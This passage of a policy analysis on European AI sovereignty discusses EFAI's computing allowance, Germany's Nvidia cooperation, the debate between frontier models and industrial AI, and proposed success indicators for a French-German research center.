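| JUPITER's main section | 24,000 | 210 million |
| One planned gigafactory | 25,000 to 100,000 | 219 to 876 million |

The comparison is rough because newer chips do more in an hour. Still, EFAI's share would equal nearly half of JUPITER's capacity, and it is to come from public computers. If the countries take the hours from existing machines rather than new ones, other researchers, possibly including those at DFKI and Inria, will have less computing time.

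No source confirms that DFKI or Inria takes part in EFAI. The Élysée names two private partners, Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, so even this laboratory is not purely European. Its founders want it to take on research "far too demanding in computing power and engineering scale for academic labs", which suggests that they don't see existing institutes as a substitute. The private money alone is €160 million a year, about 1.7 times DFKI's whole output in 2025. The center could still help EFAI by testing its models in factories and hospitals and by training people for it. The center could also lose people to EFAI, which can probably pay better with that much money.

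Separately, on 3 December, eight large European companies pledged to work together on projects to speed up AI development, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* in Hürriyet Daily News. French President Emmanuel Macron said there was "no other choice for Europeans".

### Germany's cooperation with Nvidia

On 19 October 2026 the German government announced a cooperation with Nvidia at an investment summit in Berlin. The investment is reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros and will bring Nvidia chips to Germany, probably for training AI models, industry and robotics. Siemens and Deutsche Telekom are among the companies involved, and companies would keep control of their data, according to first reports. The German Science Media Center, which collects expert comments for journalists, had asked researchers for their views before the announcement and published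 them in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026).

Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, thinks the cooperation makes sense because German companies quickly get access to powerful technology that they can't realistically do without. He likes the plan to let companies adapt the models and run them themselves. But he warns against mistaking such a partnership for sovereignty. He also considers hundreds of millions far too little.

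Björn Ommer of LMU Munich calls the cooperation a necessary bridge. In his view, a country that shuts itself off from the best chips today also loses the chance to develop its own AI systems. His priority is that Europeans control the operation, data and use of the machines while they build up other suppliers. Of the layers above, the cooperation helps with computing power but does not reduce the dependence on chips. It would slightly deepen that dependence if more German software came to rely on Nvidia's tools.

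Deutsche Telekom's existing AI factory was a billion-euro partnership for up to 10,000 processors, or about €100,000 per processor, including buildings and software. At that ratio, a sum between €100 million and €999 million for the new cooperation would pay for roughly 1,000 to 10,000 processors. Telekom expected its site to raise Germany's AI computing power by about half, so the new cooperation could make a visible difference within Germany. But even 10,000 processors would be far fewer than the smallest planned gigafactory would have.

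### Frontier models or industrial AI?

Researchers disagree about where Europe should put its effort. The *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap* from ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research center, argues for frontier models, the most capable general ones. It says that Germany and Europe never became leaders in computing but have a second chance with AI, which is still at an early stage. Most modern applications draw their knowledge and problem-solving ability from an underlying general model, so anyone without one must build on somebody else's.

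Europe had no language model large enough to serve as a starting point for specialized industrial models, according to *Rückenwind für die KI-Entwicklung in Deutschland und Europa* (2025), an announcement by the German AI association, KI Bundesverband. Developers often make a small, cheap model by training it on a large model's answers, so they need the large one first. The association was announcing SOOFI, a project in which six German research institutions are developing open models.

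Glauner and his colleague Ommer, by contrast, are skeptical of a race for ever larger language models. Glauner would focus on efficient models and on industrial AI, robotics and chips built into devices, where Germany has strong companies, valuable data and high quality standards. He thinks computing power is less of an obstacle than capital, entrepreneurship and regulation. Ommer stresses cost, because a frontier language model takes far more resources than models for other kinds of data. After training, the developer also has to pay to run the model and secure it, including its ability to act on its own.

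The figures on computing mostly support Ommer. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. EFAI's yearly allowance would cover three such runs, with almost nothing left for experiments, and the leading companies have since moved far beyond that model. Stable Diffusion, the image generator that grew out of work by Ommer's group, needed roughly 150,000 GPU-hours in 2022, and EFAI's allowance would cover more than 600 such runs a year. Image and video models have grown too, so the difference in computing needs is probably smaller now, but a European laboratory can clearly do more with its hours on models other than language models.

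The industrial side also has a weak point. General models have become much better at work that used to need a specialized program. They write and test software, operate other programs, and carry out long tasks with little help. If this continues, a European company that specializes in applications may get most of its product's value from the general model underneath, whose owner can raise the price or, as in June, withdraw it. Glauner's condition that companies should be able to adapt and run the models themselves partly answers this, but it requires somebody to keep publishing good models that companies can download.

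The strongest downloadable models are now mostly Chinese and some months behind the American leaders. That delay hardly matters for the assistant that reads fault reports, but it matters more in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the newer model. This may be why a cybersecurity center argues so firmly for frontier models. Chinese models also fit badly with the French and German governments' preference for trusted partners. Nobody in China can remotely switch off a downloaded copy, but it is hard to rule out that its developers trained hidden weaknesses into it.

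EFAI or a large company has a fairly good case for building European frontier models, but the center, which has no announced budget or computers, has a poor one. The manufacturers in the industry dialogue wanted models specialized for their machines. Building those takes engineers, access to factories and patience, all of which DFKI has. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a long plan by independent experts, leaves how best to support AI adoption outside its scope. The center could work on that, as long as it builds prototypes whose underlying general model can be replaced.

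### Indicators with thresholds

The thresholds below are proposals that the founders have not adopted. They are based on the assumption that the center will start about four projects a year from the end of 2026, for a total of about eight by the end of 2028. If the center turns out to be much larger, the thresholds should be higher. Each threshold applies at the end of 2028 unless the table gives another date.

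| Indicator | Source of data | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partnerships | The center's project list, compared with French and German grant databases | At least half the projects join teams that had no joint grant before June 2026 | Fewer than one in five do |
| Exchangeable models | A published switching test for each prototype that uses an outside model | At least half can switch within five working days and lose no more than 5 percent of their correct results | No published test |
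| Computing power | EuroHPC's lists of awarded computing time | Two awards for joint DFKI-Inria teams | None |
| Shared data | NEARBY's database and the papers that cite it | Five outside groups publish results from it within two years of its release | No public database by the end of 2027 |
| Living software | Public code repositories and Software Heritage, a code archive that Inria founded | Three programs with outside contributors and a release in the past six months | No release of any program in the past year |
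| Regular users | Named customers and the EU's register of public contracts | Three organizations have used a result for a year without grant money | None by the end of 2029 |
| European control | License terms and company registers | Every exclusive license lets the institutes recover the rights after a takeover from outside the EU | A foreign buyer acquires a key result and the institutes can't recover it |
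| Joint doctorates | The French thesis register and lists from German universities | Ten new doctorates with supervisors at both institutes | No more than in the two and a half years before the signing |

There is no indicator for chips because the center has so little influence on them. A prototype that runs on processors from two makers would be a welcome extra, but both makers would probably be American.

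The switching test is the only one that the center would have to design itself. Its engineers give the same tasks to the current model and to the spare, and calculate

L = (Q₁ − Q₂) / Q₁,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of tasks that each model gets right. Suppose the fault-report assistant answers 180 of 200 questions correctly with its usual model and 171 with the spare. Then *L* is 5 percent, just within the limit. With only 200 questions, though, luck plays a part. If only the usual model was right on 15 questions and only the spare on 6, the difference of 9 is about twice the square root of 21, the number of questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. That is roughly the point at which statisticians stop blaming chance. A test with 1,000 questions would give a clearer answer, and the engineers should repeat it whenever they update either model.

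Several of the other indicators are easy to manipulate. Two old partners can add a third team and present the collaboration as new, or a friendly company can claim to use software that its staff never open. The best check is for an evaluator to spend an hour on the phone with staff at each named user. The two governments may also provide an outside check. According to BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026), a new forum of companies, researchers and officials is to help carry out the two countries' joint digital agenda. Its first tasks include a catalog of sovereign digital products and a common method for assessing critical dependencies. A catalog entry would be weak evidence, since the ministries will want to fill the catalog, but an assessment of a center prototype by people who didn't build it would be much more useful.

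The number of regular users and the ability to replace the underlying models deserve the most weight. A prototype that nobody uses doesn't make anyone more independent, however good the research. A popular product makes its users more dependent if it stops working when one American company is ordered to cut off service, even if a French-German team wrote all the code.

These measurements require a record of where DFKI and Inria stood before the center existed. The institutes would need to count their joint grants, shared doctoral students, maintained programs and outside users as of June 2026. Someone at each institute could probably do this in a few weeks now, while the people who ran the earlier projects are still there to ask.
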